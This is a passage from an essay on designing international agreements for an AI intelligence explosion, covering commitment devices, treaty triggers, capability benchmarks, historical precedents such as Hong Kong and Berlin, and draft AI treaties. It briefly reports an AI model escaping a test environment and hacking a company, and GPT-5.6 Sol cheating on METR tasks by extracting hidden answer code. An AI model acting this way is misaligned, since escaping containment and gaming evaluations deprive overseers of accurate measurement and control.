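Aster can't commit itself either. Fearon notes that the declining state could avoid a preventive war if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. In the two-period example, suppose Aster could guarantee a war next year if Brill withheld the promised 0.1. Brill would then keep its promise, because that would leave it with 0.9, while it could expect only 0.8 from fighting. But by next year Aster would have nothing to gain from carrying out the threat.

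A machine could carry out the agreed response even after power has shifted. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand was a crude version, meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Forethought imagines AI systems that could match each penalty to the size of the breach. A country could also install a system that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. Unlike most penalties, this one wouldn't depend on how much strength the side that lost power had left.

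Convincing the other side is difficult. If Brill installs a system to punish itself, Aster needs to know that the system works, that Brill has no hidden way to switch it off, and that next year's much more capable AI won't find one. Forethought recognises that this brings back the problem of observing the rival, since Aster must now observe Brill's punishment system. Inspectors would have to understand how that system would be likely to behave in a crisis that had never happened.

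The retaliation could also be triggered by mistake. If officials can call it off after a false alarm, they can also call it off after a real breach, when retaliating would no longer benefit them. Otherwise they have to trust the machine completely, and current AI systems don't merit that trust. 80,000 Hours describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company.

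Automatic retaliation also has to hurt. Against a Brill that could win without losses, Aster's guaranteed war would be no threat at all.

### A joint enforcer, or a joint project

If neither side can bind itself, the two could build an enforcer stronger than both. Forethought describes an impartial military, created jointly by the US and China and controlled by AI systems that the two countries had designed to enforce their agreement. For Brill, this military would replace the missing court. An enforcer that could reliably impose a fine of 0.2 would be enough to protect a promise worth 0.1.

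The enforcer would have to stay stronger than either country throughout an intelligence explosion, so both would have to keep supplying it with their best technology. It would also be the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks putting an AI in control of the enforcer might solve this, because joint designers could in principle make the AI's motives tamper-proof and easy to check. But nobody can yet do that for systems far more capable than people. If the designers got it wrong, they would give an unreliable AI more military power than any state.

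Merging only some functions is less drastic. Members of the European Union gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make themselves too dependent on each other to fight. Forethought also cites Goldstein and Salib, who proposed in 2025 that rival powers develop the most advanced AI together. If Aster and Brill had jointly owned Corran's arms factories, the factories would not have strengthened Brill alone, so Brill would have needed to promise less.

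But joint ownership doesn't prevent one partner from seizing the shared facilities on its own territory. The partners could divide the work so that neither half was useful alone, but each would then worry that the other was secretly building the missing half. The first steps could also be dangerous, because sharing research might strengthen the rival. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns feared he would use the advantage to press for more, and the refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. A company asked to give its best methods to a joint laboratory might have the same fear.

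European integration also took decades. Two rivals that began merging their AI projects after an intelligence explosion had started would probably have too little time to become dependent on each other. Growing in step looks like the most promising of these devices to start with, because it keeps the breach small enough for ordinary penalties to matter. The others could reinforce it, but most need either a losing side that can still do harm or technology that the parties do not yet trust.

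### Hong Kong and the public promise

Most agreements between states have no such mechanisms. Governments sign in public and rely on the embarrassment of breaking their word. Hong Kong shows how far embarrassment can hold a government to its promise when everyone knows the date of the handover and the promise has to last for decades.

Britain held most of Hong Kong's land on a 99-year lease that ran out in 1997, and it did not think the rest could survive alone, so China could wait. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, Britain agreed to hand over the whole territory on 1 July 1997. China declared that Hong Kong would keep its capitalist system, its own laws, independent courts and freedoms such as speech and assembly, with a high degree of autonomy except in defence and foreign affairs. These policies were to remain unchanged for 50 years. The two governments registered the declaration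 with the United Nations in 1985, so there was no doubt about the text or who had signed it.

Britain and China did not include a court, an arbitrator or a penalty in their Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. A joint liaison group met to discuss how to carry out the declaration, but it had no power over either government and stopped work at the start of 2000. China doesn't accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Britain could not take a dispute there without China's consent.

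China kept much of the bargain for many years, though people in Hong Kong argued constantly about how much. Britain first declared a serious breach in 2016, over the removal of the bookseller Lee Bo to the mainland. It declared two more in 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong and then set rules that disqualified elected legislators. In March 2021, after Beijing decided to overhaul Hong Kong's elections, Britain declared that China was in a state of ongoing non-compliance.

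China rejects these findings. In 2017, a foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document that no longer had any practical meaning, and said that Britain had no right to supervise Hong Kong after the handover. Chinese officials have also argued that the 50-year policies were China's own statement of intent and not a promise to Britain. The text gives this argument some support, because China alone declares the policies. But in a later paragraph both governments agree to implement the preceding declarations, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese reading.

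Publicity did have some effect. Britain could point to a public text, and when China broke it, Britain suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and opened a route to citizenship for millions of its residents, while the US ended the territory's special trade treatment. China was evidently willing to accept these penalties. In 1997 Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of the mainland's, so frightening off its investors would have been very expensive. By 2020 it was less than 3%. Hong Kong's smaller relative size probably isn't the whole explanation, since the huge protests of 2019 also made Beijing much keener to take control. But it fits the two-period example, because the penalty for breaking the promise shrank relative to China's economy while the temptation grew.

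Britain had handed over all of Hong Kong in one night and had nothing left to withhold. The two governments had agreed on the exact minute of the transfer, but not on who would decide whether China was keeping its side of the bargain.

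## Defining the event that triggers the agreement

Britain and China could set the exact minute of the Hong Kong handover because they were carrying it out themselves. Aster and Brill can't choose when Corran falls, so they had to describe the event instead, as either 72 hours without control of the capital or an abandoned weapons depot. These conditions still leave a lot of room for disagreement.

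### What a usable trigger needs

Both sides must be able to observe the event. Aster can watch the depot from its own frontier, but Brill would have to take Aster's word that the guards had left, unless it had satellite pictures or an officer at the depot.

Neither side should be able to fake the event or hide it. Aster could fake it by bribing the guards to go home, and Brill could hide it by paying a few loyal battalions to hold the capital long after the government had stopped governing.

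The trigger also has to come early enough for the response to work. Waiting 72 hours may be fine for the port, but a militia could empty the depot in one night, so the neighbours set a separate condition for the depot.

Finally, the agreement has to name someone who declares that the event has happened. Aster and Brill forgot to do this. If rebels hold the capital for two days, lose it for an hour, and take it back, Aster may think the 72 hours are nearly up while Brill thinks they have just restarted. Aster's specialists could then cross the border when Brill regards the crossing as an invasion.

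These requirements are hard to satisfy all at once. The earliest signs of a collapse, such as unpaid soldiers and rumours of a coup, are also the easiest to dispute or fake. By the time nobody can deny that Corran has fallen, the weapons may be gone.

### False alarms and missed alarms

In a false alarm, the parties respond to an event that hasn't happened. Aster, for example, would send 2,000 specialists into a country that still had a government and an army. In a missed alarm, the event happens and nobody responds. If the event is a capability jump, a false alarm might halt a country's AI research for months and make the next alarm harder to believe. After a missed alarm, one side might be too strong for the others to hold it to its promise by the time anyone invoked the agreement.

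How sure the parties should be before they respond depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false alarm costs F, a missed alarm costs M, and p is the chance that the event is real, responding is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missed alarm at the depot would do Aster 90 units of harm and a false one 10. Aster should want to act once it is 10% sure that the guards have gone. Brill is further from the weapons and more worried about Aster's army, so it puts both harms at 20 units and wants to be 50% sure. If the evidence suggests a 30% chance that the guards have gone, Aster will want to act and Brill won't, even though they agree on all the facts.

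When the event is rare, even a good test will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 monthly checks on AI laboratories, and a dangerous jump in capability is under way during 10 of them. Their test detects 90% of real jumps but also goes off in 5% of the other checks. The table shows the results of using one such test, or two whose errors are unrelated.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Real jumps caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
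|---|---|---|---|
| One test goes off | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Either of two tests goes off | 9.9 | 97 | 9% |
| Both tests go off | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |

Requiring both tests to go off removes nearly all the false alarms and misses only about one additional real jump in every ten, which is the main argument for using several indicators instead of a single measurement. Two readings are also harder to fake than one.

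The gain from using several indicators depends on their errors being unrelated, but AI measurements often share flaws. If a company keeps its best model secret, every test that covers only released models will miss it. The parties also have to agree how many indicators are enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. That result would have brought into force a treaty that required acceleration in three measures, but not one that required it in all four.

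### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces a measurement that seems well suited to a trigger. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Because this is a single number in hours, two governments could in principle write a threshold such as 50 hours into an agreement.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it treated cheating (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts that involved cheating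 raised it to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

With a trigger at 50 hours, the US could say the model was well below the line and China could say it was far above, both citing the same test runs. They could avoid this by agreeing on a scoring rule beforehand, but both obvious rules have flaws. Counting it as success when a model breaks into the test exaggerates the model's engineering skill, because it hasn't done the task. Counting it as failure gives a low score to a model that is good at breaking into things, which is one of the abilities a rival would fear most. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes the instructions could raise or lower the score.

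A rival such as Beijing would also be unlikely to accept an all-clear issued under METR's terms of access. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private data.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, does its own testing and keeps some of the games private, which makes cheating and favouritism harder.

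ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI designed the model to do. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

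Differences in how models are tested could cause a false alarm. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The comparison showed a lead of 92 percentage points. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra's lead was 55 points, which is still very large. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described tripling Sol's scores by retaining its reasoning and condensing its conversations. That change of settings would have triggered a treaty that set its threshold at a threefold rise in scores.

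The same sensitivity could also cause a missed alarm. Strands Agents claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, so it deserves some suspicion. But if it is even roughly right, an older model already had most of the ability that seemed to arrive with Astra, and the official score didn't show it.

A rival could probably accept ARC Prize as the tester, provided both sides chose the harness before signing. For a trigger, the parties want to know what a model can do with the best tools available, so they would need something closer to the Provider Adapter than to the Standard harness, which is fairer for comparing companies. They would also have to stop developers from submitting a deliberately poor harness.

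Agreeing on what a high score means would be harder. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A government could accept the 99.9% score and still deny that any power had shifted. The games also couldn't measure another jump in capability, because a model can't score much above 99.9%.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

Puzzle scores are at best an indirect sign of an intelligence explosion, but Anthropic has tried to measure the process directly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to calculate its August figure of 26% for the share of its AI research led by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

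A rival government can't read Anthropic's Slack messages, so it couldn't check the 26%. Even if it could, the figure wouldn't show how fast the research was going.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the speed of AI progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets it when the company comes to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year, provided that AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup and the trend looks likely to bring still more acceleration. This is close to what a treaty on intelligence explosions would be designed to detect. In 2026, well-informed people with much the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

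In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already passed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not passed it by that date.

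METR also made a new estimate after about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the result as 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

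On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment of a new model, Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day Anthropic told prospective investors that the company had met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because Anthropic based the one to investors on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

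A treaty would therefore have to specify a standard of proof as well as a threshold. With a threshold of 2 and a reading of 1.9, neither a rule based on the best estimate nor one requiring 95% confidence would have triggered the response, but a rule requiring only that a doubling be plausible would have. The choice of rule matters more here than whether the threshold is 1.8 or 2, although drafters tend to spend their effort on the threshold.

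Including expectations in the definition triggers the agreement earlier. Benchmark scores lag because the research that produced a model is over by the time the model does well on a test. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't observe expectations, and Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

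Outside inspection has limits. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the decision by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

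That worry is reasonable, and it would be much worse between rival governments. The evidence that would convince China that an American company had sped up might also reveal how the company did it. Without that evidence, China would have to rely on the company's judgement, which has not always been well supported. In May, an earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

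### Leaving the decision to a panel

An expert panel could examine the secret evidence and publish only its finding. It could also consider factors that the drafters hadn't foreseen. METR's three time horizon readings for GPT-5.6 Sol proved unusable, so a treaty that relied on that measure alone would have left its parties unable to tell whether the trigger had been met. METR's staff instead used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

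But experts disagree, as METR's did over Anthropic's threshold. If the US and Chinese governments each appointed half of an expert panel, its members might vote for whichever answer suited their own government. A panel that wasn't required to meet could also delay an unwelcome decision until it no longer mattered.

Combining a panel with indicators helps with some of these problems. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the panel must meet and decide whether the event is real. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary meeting rather than an unnecessary pause, so the parties can set the thresholds low and catch more real jumps. MacAskill's proposed convention would start roughly this way, though the US-China channel on AI still has no agreed thresholds for an alert.

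The agreement would also need a deadline for the panel's decision and a rule for what happens if the panel misses it. Suppose each government appoints two members, those four choose a fifth, and the panel has seven days to decide. If a missed deadline means no response, the government that is pulling ahead can prevent one by having its members stall. If it means a full response, the other government can force a pause the same way. A short, limited response while the panel finishes its work would give both governments less reason to stall.

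The panel would also need a right to the data. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that almost all the evidence on automated research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic because Anthropic invited it in, which a company that was secretly racing ahead would presumably not do.

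### Who may declare an emergency

Governments have the same problem at home, where the official who declares an emergency often gains powers by doing so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, discussed this in October 2026. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but the laws define a disaster so broadly that a governor could probably apply them to AI. The governor might then be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement or seize private property.

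Cato wants legislatures to settle the limits before anyone is tempted to abuse these powers. To issue a declaration, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, and neither would a company's internal warning that no outsider had examined. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it quickly, for example within 14 days. An approved declaration would still expire after a fixed period, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence.

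During the COVID-19 pandemic, states answered these questions only after governors had used their emergency powers. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Cato thinks this timing made the reforms needlessly partisan.

Anthropic's statement to investors would not justify declaring an emergency under Cato's standard, because it rested on company forecasts that the public could not examine. That standard seems right for a power as drastic as seizing property. But Cato's example of a suitable trigger is an AI system disrupting the power grid, and an agreement about a capability jump can't always wait for such an incident, because it has to work before the damage begins.

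Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would let the authorities act earlier. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he proposed a law on 30 November 2026 that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or deploying it internally. Regulators could block either step if they found the risks unacceptable. Amodei has not proposed a numerical threshold for unacceptable risk, so much would depend on who the regulators were. The proposal also comes from a company that the law would regulate, although it would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors.

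Anthropic has adopted a much simpler trigger for itself, the arrival of a new advanced model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company will wait 14 days before using any such model to help build its successors. With this trigger, nobody has to measure how much research has sped up, but a company could keep improving an existing model and never call it new.

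Cato's time limit would also be useful between states, because it makes false alarms less harmful. Brill wanted to be 50% sure before Aster's specialists entered Corran, because it rated the harm from a false alarm at 20. Suppose the specialists had to leave after 14 days unless Brill agreed that the alarm was real, and that this reduced the harm to 5. Brill would then accept their entry once it was 20% sure, which is much closer to Aster's 10%. However, Brill would have to be confident that the specialists would leave, and nobody could put the chemical weapons back as they were.

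### The case for a vaguer trigger

Some drafters would rather leave the trigger vague, because parties that know the exact threshold also know how far they can safely go. If a treaty restricted companies once their research had doubled in speed, a company that reported a 1.9-fold speedup might be honest, but it would also have an obvious reason not to report a twofold one. When nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, cautious parties stay further away from it, and it is harder to design a model or a test result to fall just short.

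A vague trigger can also cover events that its drafters did not foresee. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 refers to "an armed attack" without listing every form an attack might take, so the allies could apply it in 2001 to the 11 September attacks, in which terrorists used hijacked airliners. A list of troop movements drawn up in 1949 would not have covered those attacks.

But the allies trusted one another and wanted to help. Rivals are more likely to interpret a vague phrase in their own favour, and whichever has just become stronger can insist on its interpretation. If the agreement allowed Aster to enter Corran whenever order had "seriously broken down", Aster could treat one bad riot as permission to invade.

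How vague the trigger can be depends mainly on what it allows. An unnecessary meeting wastes an afternoon, so Aster and Brill could let either side call a meeting of the liaison officers whenever it was worried, without proof. But before any specialists crossed the border, an officer from each side should have to confirm that the guards had left the depot, and Brill would also want to know who had paid them to leave.

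## Deciding what the parties promise to do

Once officers from both sides have confirmed that the guards have left Corran's depot, Aster and Brill have to keep their promises about the depot, the port and the river. They could have promised much less, such as only to meet within a day of the collapse and decide then what to do.

The parties have four main choices to make about the response. They can promise to act or to hold back, and the response can start automatically or only after they have talked. They can agree on the outcome in advance or only on how they will negotiate it. They also have to decide how long the response, and the agreement itself, will last.

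### Acting or holding back

A promise to hold back is usually easier to check than a promise to act. A single soldier on the wrong bank of the river would break the first kind, and Aster can watch the river. But if Brill promises to keep the port open, then lets in one ship a day and blames a shortage of pilots, Aster will have trouble proving that Brill broke its promise. Promises to act also cost money before anything happens, since Aster has to train specialists it may never send. But if the parties promised only to hold back, the chemical weapons would go to whoever reached the depot first.

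Restraint loses much of this advantage with AI, because a data centre that has stopped training a new model can look the same from outside as one that is still training.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let any member respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, air strikes on data centres if there were credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Unusually, the other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and a council initially made up of the US and China would review the attack afterwards.

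This promise would be very hard to keep. It covers attacks on members as well as outsiders, so a government might have to accept the bombing of its own data centre without striking back. The review offers only limited protection, because the council acts by consensus and either country could presumably block a finding against itself. MIRI's *Summary* points out that states already act against threats to their security, with or without a treaty. Writing the rule down at least lets the members set limits, such as the draft's ban on permanently occupying territory.

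### Responding automatically or after consultation

An automatic response is fast and gives the parties less chance to change their minds. If looters could carry off a fifth of the remaining chemical weapons each day, they would have about half of the stock by the time the neighbours had consulted for three days. But governments hate to give up the decision to use force, and an automatic response to a false alarm could start the very fighting that Aster and Brill want to avoid.

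The United States, Britain and France faced this choice in Berlin. All three had troops in West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany, and relied on road, rail and air routes to reach them. They had been unprepared when the Soviets blockaded the city in 1948, and had to supply it by air. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to hand control of the routes to East Germany.

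In April 1959 the three governments set up a secret planning staff, codenamed Live Oak, under General Lauris Norstad, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe. Pedlow (2011), in *Military Planning for Berlin Emergency (1961-1968)*, says the staff's task was to plan how to respond to a blockade without relying on another airlift.

The planned responses started small. Archivportal-D's *Sonderstab LIVE OAK (Bestand)*, a German archive catalogue, lists the plans by code name. In Free Style, a single company of soldiers from several countries would set out for Berlin from Helmstedt, on the West German side of the border, to test how serious the blockade was. In Trade Wind, a stronger force would try to open the motorway. June Ball involved a large formation from all three countries. The plans also included airlifts, some with military protection.

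Free Style was partly a way to find out whether the trigger had occurred. If the Soviets let the company through, there was no blockade to respond to. Planners had this idea from the start. Archivportal-D lists a May 1959 planning paper on an "Initial Probe of Soviet Intentions" and another, from six weeks later, on more elaborate measures.

The allies chose the routes and the size of each force in advance, and in July 1959 Norstad gave instructions to the British general who would command the operations. If the confrontation spread, command could pass from Live Oak to NATO, which drew up its own plans in case Live Oak's failed. NATO's plans included ground and air operations along the routes, naval pressure on the Soviet bloc worldwide and, possibly, a demonstrative use of nuclear weapons.

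Governments kept the decision to carry out any of this. SHAPE (1962), NATO's military headquarters in Europe, described NATO's plans as "a catalogue of military measures" from which to choose. NATO's members approved these plans in principle in October 1962, but specified that nobody could select or carry one out until governments had made a political decision when the time came. A group of ambassadors in Washington supervised Live Oak's plans in a similar way.

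Khrushchev renewed his threats in June 1961, and on the night of 12 August East Germany began to seal off West Berlin with what became the Berlin Wall. NATO considers the allies much better prepared for this crisis than for the one in 1948. But the Wall stopped East Germans from getting out and left the allies' routes from West Germany open, so it did not call for Free Style or any of the larger operations. In October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, but that dispute was over how Allied officials entered East Berlin, not over access to West Berlin.

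The crisis did speed up the planning. West German officers joined Live Oak as liaisons, and the staff moved to NATO's military headquarters to coordinate its plans with NATO's. Still, NATO did not approve its own plans until 14 months after the Wall went up, after long and sometimes tense discussions about when the whole alliance should take over.

The plans settled the routes, forces and commander, so leaders facing a blockade would have had far fewer decisions to make in a hurry. NATO also credits the plans with helping to keep Berlin from setting off a general war. That broader claim is harder to defend, because NATO is judging its own work. It is also hard to test, because the Soviet Union never imposed another full blockade and the governments never had to decide whether to fight their way through.

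Rivals can't simply copy this arrangement. The three allies could leave the final decision open because each expected the others to want West Berlin to survive. If Corran falls and Brill inherits its arms factories, Brill may refuse the consent Aster needs. One compromise is to make only the first, small step automatic. Officers from both sides could go to the depot gate at once, and the specialists would follow after the two governments had talked. MIRI proposes something similar for its limits on AI. The head of the treaty's technical body could change key limits in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need approval from the US and China.

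### Settling the outcome or only the procedure

If Aster and Brill settle now who will run the port, Aster has some protection if Brill becomes stronger. They could instead agree only on how to negotiate, which would let both wait to see whether the port still works before deciding who runs it.

States have sometimes agreed on a procedure before agreeing on specific limits. In 1985 the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer committed its members mainly to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on chemicals that deplete ozone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that AI moves too fast to copy this exactly, so some restrictions would have to apply while the parties worked out the rest.

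MacAskill's proposed convention, which Forethought published as work in progress, follows this principle by pausing AI development while delegates negotiate. The US would promise to stop developing frontier AI for one month when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. A panel of leading experts would decide when that point had come, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data.

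MacAskill wants the pause to start before any country is far more powerful than the rest, so that a rival can still credibly threaten to steal an American model, withhold essential equipment or, in the extreme, use nuclear weapons. But he also wants to wait until politicians can see that the explosion is close and AI systems are good enough to help people think through the issues.

During the month, the US would hold a convention. Any country could send delegates if it verifiably paused its own frontier development and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). The delegates would draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers, including limits on AI, who may claim resources in space, what rights digital beings should have, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. If a month proved too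 short, they could extend the convention, or at least agree to delay steps that would be hard to reverse, such as grabbing resources in space.

MacAskill expects the US to make the final decisions, because he thinks a plan that gave the delegates more equal power would be much less feasible politically. He compares the convention with the founding of the United Nations. Membership was partly a reward for joining the war against the Axis powers, but the US, by his account, wrote almost all of the charter.

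He sees an advantage in naming a definite moment, since politicians find it easier to respond to a clear event than to gradual acceleration. It would also give think tanks a reason to start drafting treaties years ahead, much as people often do most of the work on a new constitution before the convention meets.

### Objections to the convention

One objection is that the leader has little reason to pause: if the US is ahead, it could gain far more power by carrying on. MacAskill replies that pausing would make rivals less likely to steal models, interrupt supplies or attack. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about a process that could undermine their own positions, and thinks they act on ideology as well as national interest.

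Pausing might reduce the US lead over China only modestly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts that lead at around seven months. The US would lose about a seventh of it if it paused and China refused to, and the lead would stay roughly the same if both paused. MacAskill accepts that the plan might fail if the leader were only a few months ahead.

The pause would also give other countries an extra month to steal the leader's model weights. MacAskill thinks they would gain more by joining the convention. But in his reply about the leader's incentives, he argues that the US would give up little, which would make attending less valuable to other countries and theft more attractive. He could answer, as in the case for early sharing deals, that even a small share is worth a lot to a country that is likely to lose. In that case, though, the US would do better to promise that share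 before the convention than to leave delegates hoping for it.

It is also unclear how a country would prove within a month that it had paused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows a member five days to explain suspicious activity. If the US and China then approve an inspection, the member has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Even this timetable could use up a fifth of the month before anyone looked inside a data centre, and it assumes the inspectors have already agreed on what to look for.

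If AI capabilities surged over days or weeks, the delegates might meet too late. MacAskill considers such a fast takeoff very unlikely, and his best guess is that capabilities will accelerate over several months or a few years. He suggests that if governments could agree beforehand, the pause could start as soon as AI crossed the threshold, even if the delegates needed more time to assemble. If progress turned out to be slow, ordinary politics could handle it, and he sees no significant harm in holding the convention anyway.

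The treaties might have no force, because the US could soon be strong enough to ignore them. MacAskill replies that the US might choose to keep them anyway, or that delegates could build in enforcement, for example by agreeing to carry out further AI development through an international collaboration. The first reply relies on US goodwill. Joint development would raise all the usual difficulties of an international project, and the delegates would have only a few weeks to solve them.

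A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the proposal worried that the explosion might never come, and that governments could spend years waiting for it while neglecting dangers that build up gradually. MacAskill does say that the convention shouldn't replace earlier conferences on the same issues, which partly addresses this worry. The commenter also thought that some countries might make larger concessions because they never expected to have to honour them. That would make signatures easier to collect, but those countries would probably be the least prepared to pause when the panel told them to.

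The reader also worried that the panel might declare an explosion too early because AI had met some benchmark, when progress was not exploding. Wasting a month would be tolerable. It would be worse if the US then regarded its promise as fulfilled and refused to pause again when the real explosion came. The promise should therefore allow for a second convention.

### Limits that bind from the first day

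MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative to his plan is to write substantive rules now. MIRI's draft treaty would do this, so the parties would not have to wait for a panel or benchmark.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times the upper limit to train. Anyone with chips in one place equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

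*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues against waiting, partly because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. If developers had already trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control everyone who could run a copy, as well as stop further training. By then, AI chips would also have spread to more places, possibly including secret state facilities.

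The dispute over Anthropic's threshold supports the point about prediction and suggests that MacAskill's panel might not recognise the start of an explosion in time.

Fixed limits on computing power become less effective as better methods let developers do more with the same amount. The draft cites a historical trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If this continued, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP could achieve what takes 10^24 today. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though it accepts that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

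The main drawback is that the US would immediately give up its technological lead, and companies and investors would bear heavy costs, to avoid a danger that many governments don't yet take seriously. MIRI admits that the political will doesn't exist today. It outlines a gradual route in which the US and China would first issue a joint declaration and track AI chips. They would then notify each other of major training runs and test ways to check how chips were being used, before adopting binding limits.

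A government that preferred MacAskill's plan could still take these early steps. They would require much less than the full treaty and would give the convention a way to check whether attending countries had paused.

### How the response ends

Aster's specialists have to leave after 90 days, whether or not they have made the weapons safe. A date is easy to check, but it may have little to do with the danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* finds the same trade-off when it compares ways of ending limits on AI. If the limits expire on a set date, developers can spend the last months preparing to race. A condition such as "AI research has made further development safe" is closer to what the parties want, but they may never agree that they have met it. If they agreed to relax the limits after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately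 cause an accident.

The US and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991 to reduce their nuclear forces. The treaty did not define success. Article XVII set a term of 15 years, with a possible five-year extension. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Because each side judged this for itself, the clause mainly required a departing state to give a reason and wait.

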